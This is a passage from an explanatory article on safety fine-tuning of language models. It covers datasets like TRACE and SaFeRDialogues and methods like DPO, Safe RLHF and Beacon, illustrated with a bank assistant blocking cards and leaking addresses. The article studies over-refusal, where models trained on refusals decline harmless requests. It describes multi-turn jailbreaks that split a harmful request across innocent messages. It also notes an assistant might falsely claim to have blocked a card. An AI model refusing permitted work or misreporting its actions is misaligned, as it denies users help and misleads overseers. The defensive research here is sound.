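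Developers often use another language model to write corrected replies, and that model makes mistakes too. *AgentAlign* (2025), a dataset for tool-using agents, takes refusals of harmful instructions from Claude 3.5 Haiku and has Mistral Large carry out benign instructions, in several steps, in a simulated environment. It then discards any benign instruction that a model refused and any harmful one that a model complied with. Without this filter, mistaken refusals would enter the training data as examples to imitate.

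This takes more work than flagging whole conversations, but a company can do some of it during normal operations. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a US customer-support pilot that collected judgements during live conversations, including which replies were preferable and what knowledge was missing. Using these judgements in training shortened the time between model updates from months to weeks. The pilot aimed to improve accuracy and helpfulness rather than safety. A bank that updated its assistant this quickly could fix a leak sooner, but the effects of a labelling mistake would also reach callers sooner.

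### Keeping the good replies

*SaFeRDialogues*, an early dataset, shows why corrections shouldn't be the only training examples. Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) built it to teach chat models to respond graciously when someone objects to an offensive remark. Crowdworkers wrote objections to unsafe remarks from earlier conversations, and other crowdworkers wrote civil replies to those objections, producing 7,881 dialogues.

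Ung and colleagues warned that training on these dialogues alone would make a model apologize far too often, even when nobody had objected, so they gave equal weight to ordinary chat. The resulting model apologized about 90 per cent of the time when someone objected to an unsafe remark, up from 19.2 per cent, and was only very slightly worse at predicting ordinary chat.

The ordinary examples also need to have the same format as the corrected ones. In one experiment, the ordinary chats came with short descriptions of the speakers, while the recovery dialogues had none. The model could treat a missing description as a sign that it should apologize. In general conversation, 25 per cent of its replies contained the word "sorry", and only 40 per cent of those apologies were appropriate.

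The bank could repeat this mistake by taking its corrected replies from its own logs and its good replies from a public chat collection. Only the corrected examples would then contain the bank's policy and tool results, so the model might learn to refuse whenever these are present, which is on every call. The bank can avoid this by taking good replies from the same flagged conversations as the corrected ones.

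In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) combined deflections and useful answers within task-oriented dialogues. They had language models write 1,080 dialogues in nine domains, including banking and travel, under instructions about what the assistant may discuss. For each dialogue, a model wrote five off-topic questions and chose which assistant turn each one should follow. For example, the user might ask how to get a pilot's licence after booking a flight. The training reply to each off-topic question was a standard apology, and the other assistant turns kept their normal answers.

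The researchers kept banking dialogues out of the training data to use as a test, and scored off-topic and on-topic turns separately. On questions written by GPT-4, a 43-billion-parameter model deflected 99.2 per cent of off-topic turns after training, up from 22.9 per cent, and answered 99.8 per cent of on-topic turns, up from 97.5 per cent. A reply counted as an answer if it showed no sign of deflection, so it could still be wrong.

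Questions written by people were harder because they strayed less obviously from the task.

| Model and source of its training dialogues | Off-topic turns deflected | On-topic turns answered |
|---|---|---|
| 43B, untrained on these dialogues | 10.1% | 99.1% |
| 43B, GPT-4 | 74.7% | 99.5% |
| 43B, Mixtral | 94.9% | 96.7% |
| 8B, Mixtral | 81.0% | 99.5% |

For every 100 off-topic questions in the test, the 43B model trained on Mixtral's dialogues deflected 20 more than the one trained on GPT-4's. But its published precision implies that it also wrongly deflected about 23 on-topic turns, compared with about 3 for the GPT-4 version. One possible cause is mislabeled training data. Mixtral sometimes presented on-topic questions as off-topic, and although Sreedhar and colleagues filtered out many of these, some may have remained. However, the 8B model trained on Mixtral's dialogues didn't show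 the same increase in wrongly deflected turns, so bad labels can't be the whole explanation.

There is no standard proportion of good replies to keep. *AgentAlign* chose its proportion through pilot experiments and added about 4,000 ordinary tool-use examples from two public collections.

### TRACE: two readings of each trajectory

An off-topic question is often recognizable from a single message. Some attackers avoid this kind of detection by spreading a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) labelled data turn by turn and used it to train models to resist such attacks.

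The dataset contains 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones, and 600 that are sensitive but benign. The adversarial conversations came from running five automated attack methods against language models. They cover 300 harmful goals, 120 of which were reserved for testing. Each sensitive conversation ends with a harmless prompt from OR-Bench, preceded by up to three turns written to lead up to it.

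Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled every trajectory in a fixed order. It listed any signs of manipulation from a set of eleven, such as emotional pressure, claims of authority and gradual escalation. Next it made the strongest case that the user's intent was benign and the strongest case that it was adversarial, and rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gave the trajectory a risk score from 1 to 5, which determined the action:

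| Risk score | Action | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | ALLOW | Full help |
| 3 | CAUTION | General help without details that would advance a harmful plan |
| 4–5 | DECLINE | Refusal or redirection |

When the action for a turn in an adversarial conversation was DECLINE, Miah and colleagues replaced the original reply with a safe refusal. They left the other replies unchanged, so the harmless early turns of an attack still served as examples of helping.

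Writing out both readings is meant to keep the model from settling on one too early. A model trained with STAIR, an earlier method that also teaches models to reason about safety before replying, refused to say where to "score decent sushi for free", apparently because of the wording. The trained TRACE model uses its benign reading. When the adversarial rating was a middling 5 or 6, its action moved from DECLINE towards ALLOW as the benign rating rose from 2 to 8.

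The labels are fairly reliable. Two graduate students independently labelled 200 trajectories, and their agreement on the action was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement with Claude was 0.82 and 0.81. Many of the disagreements with Claude came from one-point differences in risk that crossed the boundary between two actions.

That boundary matters for the bank because the address request clearly calls for DECLINE, but the card request is harder to place. Under TRACE's rules, a trajectory must score at least 3 once earlier turns have shown a harmful direction, even if answering the current message would do no harm. A labeller could decide that asking for a stranger's address meets this condition and give the card request CAUTION. CAUTION makes sense for a request for information, which an assistant can answer in general terms, but a card is either blocked or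 not. The bank would need a rule for labelling each request by what the caller is entitled to have the assistant do.

### How TRACE's training rewards replies

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 12,500 trajectories, which taught Llama-3.1-8B to write the same assessment before each reply. Users see only the reply. Reinforcement learning on another 5,700 trajectories followed. For each one, the model produced eight attempts, and training made an attempt more likely if its combined reward was above the group's average:

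A = 0.3(R_risk − mean) + 0.2(R_cues − mean) + 0.5(R_behaviour − mean).

Each mean is the average of that reward over the eight attempts. An attempt that doesn't follow the required format gets −2 on all three rewards.

R_risk compares the model's risk score with the label. An exact match earns 1, a score one point too high earns −0.2, one point too low −0.4, and any larger error −1. This slightly favours caution. On this reward alone, a model choosing between 2 and 3 should choose 3 once it assigns 3 a probability of at least 46 per cent.

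R_cues rewards the model for finding the labelled signs of manipulation and penalizes it for missing any or reporting signs that aren't labelled. Four fifths of R_behaviour comes from a judge model's assessment of whether the reply suits the labelled action. The other fifth depends on whether the model's stated action matches its own risk score.

For harmless replies, the judge's part of the reward is set as follows, then reduced by up to 30 per cent for short replies under ALLOW and CAUTION.

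| Reply | Label is ALLOW | Label is CAUTION | Label is DECLINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, useful answer | 1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Partial answer with no useful content | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Refusal | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Under ALLOW, a vague remark about card security gets no reward, so the model has an incentive to do what the caller asked, whereas under CAUTION the same remark can get as much reward as a useful answer. Raising the card request's risk score from 2 to 3 would therefore remove the incentive to block the card rather than just talk about it. The judge also scores only the text of the reply, so a bank would have to check the tool call separately to avoid rewarding an assistant that falsely says it blocked the card.

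### What TRACE achieved

Miah and colleagues tested the model against seven attack methods, two of which were not part of its training. They measured over-refusal with the harmless prompts in PHTest and XSTest. The table shows averages across the attacks and across the two prompt sets.

| Model | Attack success | Full compliance with harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 74.9% | 93.0% |
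| X-Guard | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.5% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE after supervised fine-tuning | 29.0% | 90.1% |
| TRACE after reinforcement learning | 14.5% | 93.3% |

TRACE cut attack success by about four fifths with no measurable loss of compliance on these prompts. With STAIR, attacks succeeded more than twice as often as with TRACE, and the model fully answered only about half of the harmless prompts. A model can therefore become much safer without more over-refusal, at least on tests of this kind. TRACE also cut average attack success on a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0 to 13.8 per cent.

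The comparison doesn't show that the two readings caused the difference. STAIR's training data contained no multi-turn attacks, so it was at a disadvantage on those tests however it reasoned. X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard were both trained on multi-turn attacks. X-Guard's data also included one general instruction-following example for every two attack conversations, and it kept more of the original model's compliance than Red-Queen-Guard, which learned from pairs that favoured safe replies. This is consistent with the case for keeping good replies, although the two models also used different training methods.

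In TRACE, compliance on PHTest rose from 85.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 93.0 per cent after reinforcement learning, when the sensitive but benign conversations entered the training mix. It is similarly unclear whether those conversations, the rewards or both caused the recovery. Practice on similar material may also have raised the final score, because OR-Bench prompts resemble those in PHTest and XSTest.

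A different method, also called *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses no extra good replies. It trains the model on harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply and a rejected one, and adds a penalty that discourages the model from drifting. Across five models, scores on two general tests of knowledge and common sense fell by at most 1.23 points. These tests measure whether a model still knows things, but provide little evidence about whether it would refuse a request to block a card.

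The main gap in the results from Miah and colleagues is that they don't show how the model would handle the card request. They write that a model must stay helpful on benign turns even within an adversarial conversation, but PHTest and XSTest contain only single prompts, so they can't test this. TRACE's multi-turn results don't settle it either. The model found almost no signs of manipulation in ordinary conversations, and in attacks it declined 76 per cent of the time by the seventh turn, but a model that refused everything after detecting manipulation could produce the same pattern.

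To find out, the bank could present the same card request in three settings: after an ordinary conversation, after a refused address request, and after a leaked address. It could then check the database for how often the assistant blocked the right card in each. A lower rate after the address request would show that the correction had also affected card requests, which it should not have changed.

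## How do training objectives weigh safety against helpfulness?

The training objective is the formula that training maximizes or minimizes. It determines how much a leaked address weighs relative to a failure to deactivate a card, which labelled dialogue turns alone do not specify. In every standard method, the developer sets the balance between safety and helpfulness somewhere in this formula, knowingly or not.

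### Mixing refusals with ordinary replies

Xue and colleagues write the objective of supervised fine-tuning as a weighted sum of two losses, which training then lowers:

L = α Σ ℓ(x_h, y_r) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(x_b, y_a).

The first sum covers harmful requests x_h, each paired with a refusal y_r. The second covers benign requests x_b, each paired with a helpful answer y_a. The loss ℓ(x, y) is −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to request x. The loss shrinks as the training reply becomes more likely. The coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the refusals.

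The balance between safety and helpfulness depends on the number of examples of each kind as much as on α, so a developer who leaves α unchanged still sets the balance by deciding how many refusals to include. With 500 refusals, 20,000 ordinary replies and α = 0.5, refusals carry 2.4 per cent of the total weight. Raising α to 0.9 increases their share to 18 per cent, as does adding 4,000 refusals while keeping α at 0.5.

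In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained the early open model LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful ones, paired with safe replies written by GPT-3.5, mostly refusals. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 of these safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, about 2 to 5 per cent of the mixture. With 2,000, about 9 per cent, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

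Ordinary benchmarks didn't show this damage. Scores on three question-answering tests differed by less than half a point between the model with no safety examples and the one with 2,000.

The wording of the examples also affected the result. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions. The bank's examples should therefore include callers who ask for an address, callers who demand one and callers who want one "confirmed".

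The roughly 3 per cent of safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues recommend doesn't apply directly to a bank retraining a model today, because they added those examples while first teaching a raw model to follow instructions. The bank's model would already refuse many requests, so it may need fewer refusal examples and may become overly cautious sooner.

### Choosing the pairs

For a trajectory x with a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, give a DPO loss equivalent to

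L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))].

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, so each inner logarithm measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs. The loss falls as the probability of the preferred reply rises relative to that of the rejected one.

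The coefficient β comes from the reinforcement learning objective that DPO solves indirectly, which is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reward r scores a reply, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. In the best solution, the odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one are the starting odds multiplied by e^((r_w − r_l)/β), where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the preferred and rejected replies. Suppose the assistant starts out nine times as likely to leak the address as to refuse, and the refusal has a reward one point higher. With β = 1, the odds shift by a factor of 2.7, and the leak is still about three times as likely as the refusal. With β = 0.1, they shift by a factor of about 22,000, and the refusal becomes about 2,400 times as likely as the leak.

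DPO doesn't always reach that solution. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two objectives can have different best models. When a condition stated in the paper doesn't hold, a model can lower its DPO loss by favouring the preferred reply more strongly than the best model under RLHF does.

In direct preference optimization (DPO), a larger β limits how far training moves the model from the reference model, but the loss compares the two only on replies in the training pairs. If every pair concerns an address, β does little to directly preserve how the model handles a request about a card. The balance between safety and helpfulness therefore depends mostly on which pairs the developer includes.

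Preference data can also rank unsafe replies above safe ones. Someone who ranks replies only by how well they meet the request may put a reply that discloses an address above a polite refusal. Nguyen and colleagues train on data with a separate safety label for each reply, which lets them correct such pairs. They swap the two replies if the preferred one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and drop the pair if both are unsafe.

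The developer can build preference pairs that penalize refusing harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, pairs each benign prompt with a helpful answer as the preferred reply and an over-refusal as the rejected one. It uses a natural over-refusal where one is available and a forced refusal otherwise. In the bank's case, the preferred reply would ask the caller to confirm the block, and the rejected reply would refuse to discuss her card.

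In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much safety data to use in DPO by training two models on about 260,000 general examples combined with different amounts of safety data. The safety scores below are the shares of harmless replies to 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app. The general scores are averages over twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: safety | Llama 3 8B: general | Qwen2 7B: safety | Qwen2 7B: general |
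|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.8% | 67.3% | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 70.9% | 67.3% | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 77.6% | 59.8% | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| Modified DPO, 14,000 selected examples | 90.2% | 67.9% | 90.8% | 80.4% |

The first 20,000 examples made both models much safer with almost no downside. The next 40,000 improved safety less than half as much and lowered the general scores, which don't count refusals, by about 8 points.

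The last row suggests that choosing examples well matters more than adding them. Tan and colleagues divided the safety data into prompts with dangerous content but no bad intent, prompts with bad intent but no dangerous words, and prompts with both. Safety on hidden bad intent stopped improving after about 3,000 examples of that kind, while safety on dangerous content kept rising with more data. They used these trends to select the 14,000 examples, but they also trained the same models with a modified loss that emphasizes key parts of each reply, so the result can't be attributed to selection alone.

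They attribute the slower progress on dangerous content to gaps in the models' knowledge. A model has to distinguish acetomorphine, which is heroin, from acetaminophen, a common painkiller, and examples of refusal are a poor way to teach this. When they let a trained model look up information and reflect on its reply, its safety score on such prompts rose from 72.9 to 90.1 per cent without further training. Similarly, if a bank's assistant keeps leaking addresses, clearly showing it whose record is open may help more than training it on another thousand refusals.

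### A price on harm

In reinforcement learning, a single number, λ, can set the balance between safety and helpfulness. The developer scores each reply for helpfulness, R, and for harm, C, and trains the model to maximize R − λC. λ is the weight given to harm, and it is easy to set too high.

Suppose the caller asks the assistant in one message to block her lost card and to give her another customer's address. The scores below are invented. A negative cost C means the reply is harmless, and the last three columns show R − λC for three values of λ.

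| Reply | R | C | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | −4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | **8.0** |
| Blocks the card, withholds the address | 3 | −1 | 3.1 | **3.5** | 5.0 |
| Blocks the card, reads out the address | 4 | 5 | **3.5** | 1.5 | −6.0 |

The right reply, which blocks the card, scores highest only if the safety weight λ is between 1/6 and 1. Below 1/6, the leak scores highest. Above 1, the blanket refusal does, because the model gains more reward from being even more harmless than from blocking the card, although the right reply is already safe.

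A yes-or-no harm label removes that incentive. Nguyen and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty from the reward only when a reply is unsafe. In the example, any penalty above 1 would then give the second reply the highest reward, because the refusal earns no more for safety than any other safe reply.

In practice, though, the penalty can be too large. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values from 5 to 50 on a model with half a billion parameters. Low values left too many unsafe replies, and 30 gave the best balance. From 40 upwards, the model became less helpful without becoming any safer. Their DPO-style loss used the penalty as the margin by which the safe reply must outscore the unsafe one, and they found that a large margin obscures the information about which reply is more helpful.

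### A limit that adjusts the price

A developer can set a limit on harm and maximize helpfulness within it, instead of guessing how much weight to give harm. In the table, a limit of zero for every reply rules out the leak. Of the two replies that remain, the one that blocks the card is more helpful, scoring 3 to the other's 0.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built a training method on this idea. Their annotators marked each reply as safe or harmful, then ranked pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators agreed more often on helpfulness (69.0 per cent) and safety (66.5 per cent) than on a single overall preference (61.7 per cent). One model learned to predict helpfulness (R) from the rankings and another to predict harmfulness (C), with zero as the border between harmless and harmful.

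Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible reply is harmless, Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead:

maximize E[R] subject to J ≤ 0, where J = E[C] + d.

The number d sets how strict the limit is. Training maximizes E[R] − λJ and adjusts the price λ as it goes, by the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + η λ_old J,

where η controls the speed of adjustment. If λ is 1, η is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, the price rises to 1.08. If the average cost is 2 below the limit, the price falls to 0.92. Harm thus becomes expensive when there is too much of it and cheap when there is little.

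Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and added new prompts designed to provoke harmful replies before the second and third rounds. The share of replies that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Raters also found the final model's replies more helpful, so the gain in safety didn't come from refusing everything.

*Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared a safety weight that adjusts during training with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Fixed weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either safety or helpfulness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's judgements. This is good evidence for adjusting the weight during training, at least for that model. However, the experiment covered only single-turn chat, and preference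 rankings don't measure how often the final model refused harmless requests.

A limit on average cost can still allow some harmful replies, which matters a great deal to a bank. In the example, suppose that training starts with λ = 2 and d = 0. The model refuses everything, its average cost is −4, and λ falls. Once λ drops below 1, the model blocks the card and withholds the address, which is the right reply. But the average cost is then −1, still below the limit, so λ keeps falling until it reaches 1/6 and training begins to reward leaks. The most helpful policy within the limit leaks the address one time in six.

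A stricter limit prevents this but can cause too many refusals. With d = 1, the best policy never leaks and always blocks the card. With d = 3, the only way to bring the average cost down to −3 is to refuse everything two times out of three. The developer therefore has to guess the right limit instead of a penalty weight.

The mix of requests in training also affects the result. In the earlier hypothetical bank example, only 500 of 100,000 requests called for a refusal. If ordinary replies cost −1 and a leak costs 5, an assistant that leaks on all 500 still has an average cost of −0.97, well within the safety limit. The bank should compute the limit only over requests that call for a refusal.

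Later methods try to control the worst replies as well as the average. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), versions that give more weight to the most harmful replies beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini judged the paired comparisons, which used harmful requests from HarmBench. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another successor called HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. Either approach suits a bank better than Safe RLHF, because one reply that leaks a customer's address harms that customer even if the other replies are harmless.

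### Separate rewards for harmful and benign requests

The developer can also use a different reward for each kind of request. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, do this in a method called Beacon. A reward model scores each reply for safety (r_s), utility (r_u) and honesty (r_o). For harmful requests, only safety counts. For benign requests, the reward is

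min(r_s, (r_s + r_u + r_o)/3).

Suppose refusing to block the card scores 1 for safety, 0 for utility and 1 for honesty, while blocking it scores 0.9, 1 and 1. Refusing scores higher on safety alone, but under the benign reward it gets 0.67 and blocking gets 0.9.

Beacon also applies a KL-divergence penalty for drifting from the starting model, but only on benign requests. This lets the model change its replies to harmful requests freely while staying close to its old behaviour elsewhere. Without the separate rewards or the drift penalty, Qwen3-8B trained with a version of the method refused 14.4 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts. The separate rewards alone cut this to 6.6 per cent, the drift penalty alone to 7.8 per cent, and the two together to 1.2 per cent.

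The method needs someone to label each request as harmful or benign in advance, but the caller's message contains one of each. A bank could apply the benign reward to her card request and the safety reward to her address request if it scored the two parts of the reply separately.

Chen and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning sometimes fails to correct a model at all. They study GRPO, a common form of it that, like TRACE, compares each reply with the average of its group. If all the replies in a group are equally unsafe, none is above average and the model learns nothing from their safety scores. When the model replies safely with probability p, the chance that a group of G replies contains both safe and unsafe ones is

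1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If an assistant withholds the address one time in 100, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts will contain both safe and unsafe replies. Beacon therefore adds a supervised loss on a safe reference reply, which gives the model an example to imitate when all its own attempts fail. The same problem arises with over-refusal. If correction has made the assistant refuse nearly every card request, comparing its attempts will rarely teach it to block cards again, so the bank will need to supply examples.

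### Weighting the turns of a conversation

All the objectives so far score one reply at a time. TAD-Align, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, designed for conversations with images, adds up scores over the turns:

r = Σ v_t (w h_t + s_t).

A judge model gives turn t a helpfulness score h_t and a safety score s_t. The coefficient w sets how much helpfulness counts, and v_t is the weight of the turn. Before this stage, the dialogue model learns to refuse by training on about 500 supervised examples.

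The weight v_t is larger for turns on which the model is inconsistent. For each turn, the method takes eight attempts and computes

U_t = (variance of the safety scores) × e^(−average safety score).

It then makes the turn's weight, v_t, proportional to e^(U_t), so a turn on which some attempts leak an address and others don't counts for more than one on which all attempts are safe. The card request would get a low weight because blocking the card and refusing to block it are both safe. That low weight would also apply to the request's helpfulness score. A bank that adopted this scheme should also give extra weight to turns on which the assistant only sometimes completes the task.

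Zhu and colleagues varied w when training Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it on eight-turn conversations. GPT-4o compared the replies with those of the untrained model, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no change.

| Helpfulness coefficient w | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8% | 54.1% | 30.0% |
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 58.2% | 28.1% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 54.1% | 29.9% |
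| 10 | 26.2% | 52.9% | 30.0% |
| Helpfulness only | 48.0% | 48.7% | 49.1% |

The untrained model's attack success rate was 48.9 per cent. Leaving helpfulness out of the reward made the model much less helpful, as expected, but surprisingly, helpfulness weights of 1 and 10 had almost the same effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that too much weight on helpfulness disrupts the pattern of refusing and then explaining that the model learned first. That doesn't explain why training on helpfulness alone gave a much higher win rate than a weight of 10, even though the two objectives are nearly the same. A weight of 0.1 worked well in this experiment, but the results are too irregular to predict what another weight would do.

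The comparison of turn weights is similarly hard to interpret. With equal weights, the helpfulness win rate was only 27.4 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent when the formula set the weights. Zhu and colleagues also report excessive refusals with equal weights, although attack success was about the same (29.5 per cent). But if the safety scores run from 0 to 1, the formula can make one turn count at most about 17 per cent more than another. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to account for the whole difference in win rate.

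A third version, which emphasized the least safe turn, cut attack success to 10.4 per cent and had a helpfulness win rate of 52.0 per cent. Zhu and colleagues prefer their own weights because those weights give better helpfulness and harmlessness win rates. A bank might reasonably choose the third version, since one leaked address does the same damage no matter how well the other turns went.

### The methods on the same tests

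Few studies run the standard methods side by side. The most useful comparison is by Chen and colleagues, who applied them all to Qwen3-8B. The first two numeric columns show harmful replies to two sets of harmful prompts, and the last shows refusals of XSTest's safe prompts.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% |
| SFT on plain refusals (DirectRefusal) | 24.4% | 28.1% | 37.6% |
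| SFT on safe replies with reasoning (ThinkSafe) | 9.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 31.9% | 34.9% | 2.0% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 30.1% | 2.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 23.2% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The widest gap in over-refusal is between two models trained with the same supervised fine-tuning objective on different examples. One refused 94 of the 250 safe prompts, while the other refused three and was also much safer. DPO and GRPO kept over-refusal low largely because they changed the model little, since most of the original harmful replies remained.

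The differences among the low refusal rates are not meaningful, because 1.2 and 2.0 per cent are only three and five prompts. A method's refusal rate can also change with the model. On a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, GRPO raised the refusal rate for the same safe prompts from 0.4 to 25.6 per cent, while Beacon left it unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues compared another group of methods on one data set of about 27,000 preference pairs. Among the existing methods, supervised fine-tuning kept the most helpfulness but was the least safe, while Safe RLHF and two DPO variants were safer but somewhat less helpful. The team's own method did better on both measures. The scores came from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models, which estimate quality and harm but don't count refusals.

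Developers often run DPO after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO can raise or lower the refusal rate. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports refusal rates at each stage for several models tested in Arabic. Four of the models have direct measurements at every stage.

| Model | Benign requests refused: start → SFT → DPO | Harmful requests refused: start → SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
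| ALLaM | 19.4% → 16.5% → 16.3% | 86.2% → 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Llama | 10.6% → 22.0% → 31.3% | 79.6% → 92.8% → 96.2% |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5% → 22.6% → 17.9% | 71.1% → 92.8% → 86.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 8.3% → 18.6% → 13.7% | 69.9% → 92.4% → 89.5% |

For the two Qwen models, DPO reversed part of the over-refusal that supervised fine-tuning had caused, but it also made them somewhat less safe. For Llama, DPO increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

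In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, the model refused 40.5 per cent of benign prompts after supervised fine-tuning on the smaller data set. Adding DPO cut this to 11 per cent, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. The paper credits DPO with teaching the model when to refuse, because DPO compares a preferred refusal with a rejected compliant response. But comparing these only on harmful requests gives the model no reason to refuse fewer harmless ones, so the improvement more likely depended on what else the training data contained.

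## Can training correct only the words that break a rule?

A reply can break a rule even when almost all of it is harmless. For example, the bank's assistant might leak the address by writing: "Of course, let me look that up. Thank you for waiting. Her address is 14 Mill Lane. Is there anything else I can help you with today?" A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This reply has about 30 tokens, and only three of them give the address away.

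DPO's label applies to the whole reply, so it can penalize the offer of further help along with the address. Supervised fine-tuning never uses the bad reply.

A more precise correction would make "14 Mill Lane" unlikely after this request and change nothing else. The developer would have to find the tokens that break the rule and then keep the change from affecting other replies.

### Early attempts to penalize bad replies

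He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, tried the direct approach on small chat models. They wrote 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", and searched for inputs that made a model likely to produce them. They then adjusted the model's weights θ to make each sentence less likely after the input that triggered it:

θ ← θ − α ∇ log P(malicious sentence | trigger),

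where α sets the size of the step. After each such step they took an ordinary training step on a normal reply, because early experiments showed that the model needed this to keep its original performance.

The corrective training worked well on the sentences themselves. In a model trained on technical-support chats, the search initially found a trigger for 16.4 per cent of them, and afterwards it found none. On a separate list of similar sentences, the rate fell from 12.6 to 2 per cent. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

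However, because words like "you" and "are" occur in many insults, the model sometimes gave them a low probability even in normal sentences. He and Glass therefore exempted six common words and the end-of-sentence marker, so that training penalized only "hate" in "i hate you". Even then, almost every word in the malicious sentences became less likely. In "i shall take my revenge", He and Glass would have liked to penalize only the last three words.

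A second experiment aimed to discourage dull replies such as "i don't know". Every penalized reply contained the end marker, and the model began to produce long, ungrammatical sentences. He and Glass attributed this to the penalty on the marker and reduced that penalty to a tenth.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used a loss that can target individual tokens:

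L = −Σ_t Σ_c β(c) log(1 − p(c | x, y_<t)).

Here x is the conversation so far and y_<t is the reply up to token t. The inner sum covers only the tokens c that the developer wants to discourage at that point, and β(c) sets how strongly to discourage each one. This works well for reducing repetition, because a program can easily pick out repeated words. To discourage contradictions, the researchers went back to penalizing every token in the contradictory reply.

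By 2019, training could therefore target single tokens, if someone could identify them. A list of common words to exempt wouldn't help the bank, because a stranger's address contains the same kinds of words and numbers as the caller's own.

### Asking people to mark the words

Reviewers could mark the offending words when they flag a conversation. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted the parts of a reply they disliked and gave reasons. The model then rewrote one highlighted part at a time, and each new version became the preferred reply in a pair with the version before it. The annotators' work took only 9 per cent longer than choosing the better of two replies.

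Human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on choices between whole replies, giving them Elo ratings of 1,634 and 1,465. But a model trained on original replies paired with complete rewrites scored 1,612, which was not significantly different from 1,634 statistically. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having a corrected version of the same reply, with little added by isolating each change.

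Annotators also rarely marked exactly the same words. This is less of a problem for a leaked address than for the matters of taste in this study, but reviewers might still disagree about whether "Of course" is part of the leak.

The near-miss pairs described earlier, in which two replies differ only in the address, pose a further problem. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO can fail catastrophically on pairs that differ by small edits, and used a different preference loss for their own pairs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) explains that the preferred reply can become less likely even while the DPO loss keeps falling. A bank that trains on near-miss pairs should check that the good replies have become more likely.

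### How DUET finds the words

DUET, the WeChat team's method for prohibitions that operators add at run time, doesn't require anyone to mark the words that break a rule. Li, Li and Que find those words by comparing two identical copies of a teacher model, only one of which sees the prohibition.

The student first writes its own reply to a query. At each token t, both copies of the teacher read the reply so far and give a probability for every possible next token v. Call these p⁺_t(v) for the copy that sees the rule and p⁻_t(v) for the copy that doesn't. The disagreement score is

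d_t = D(p⁺_t, p⁻_t),

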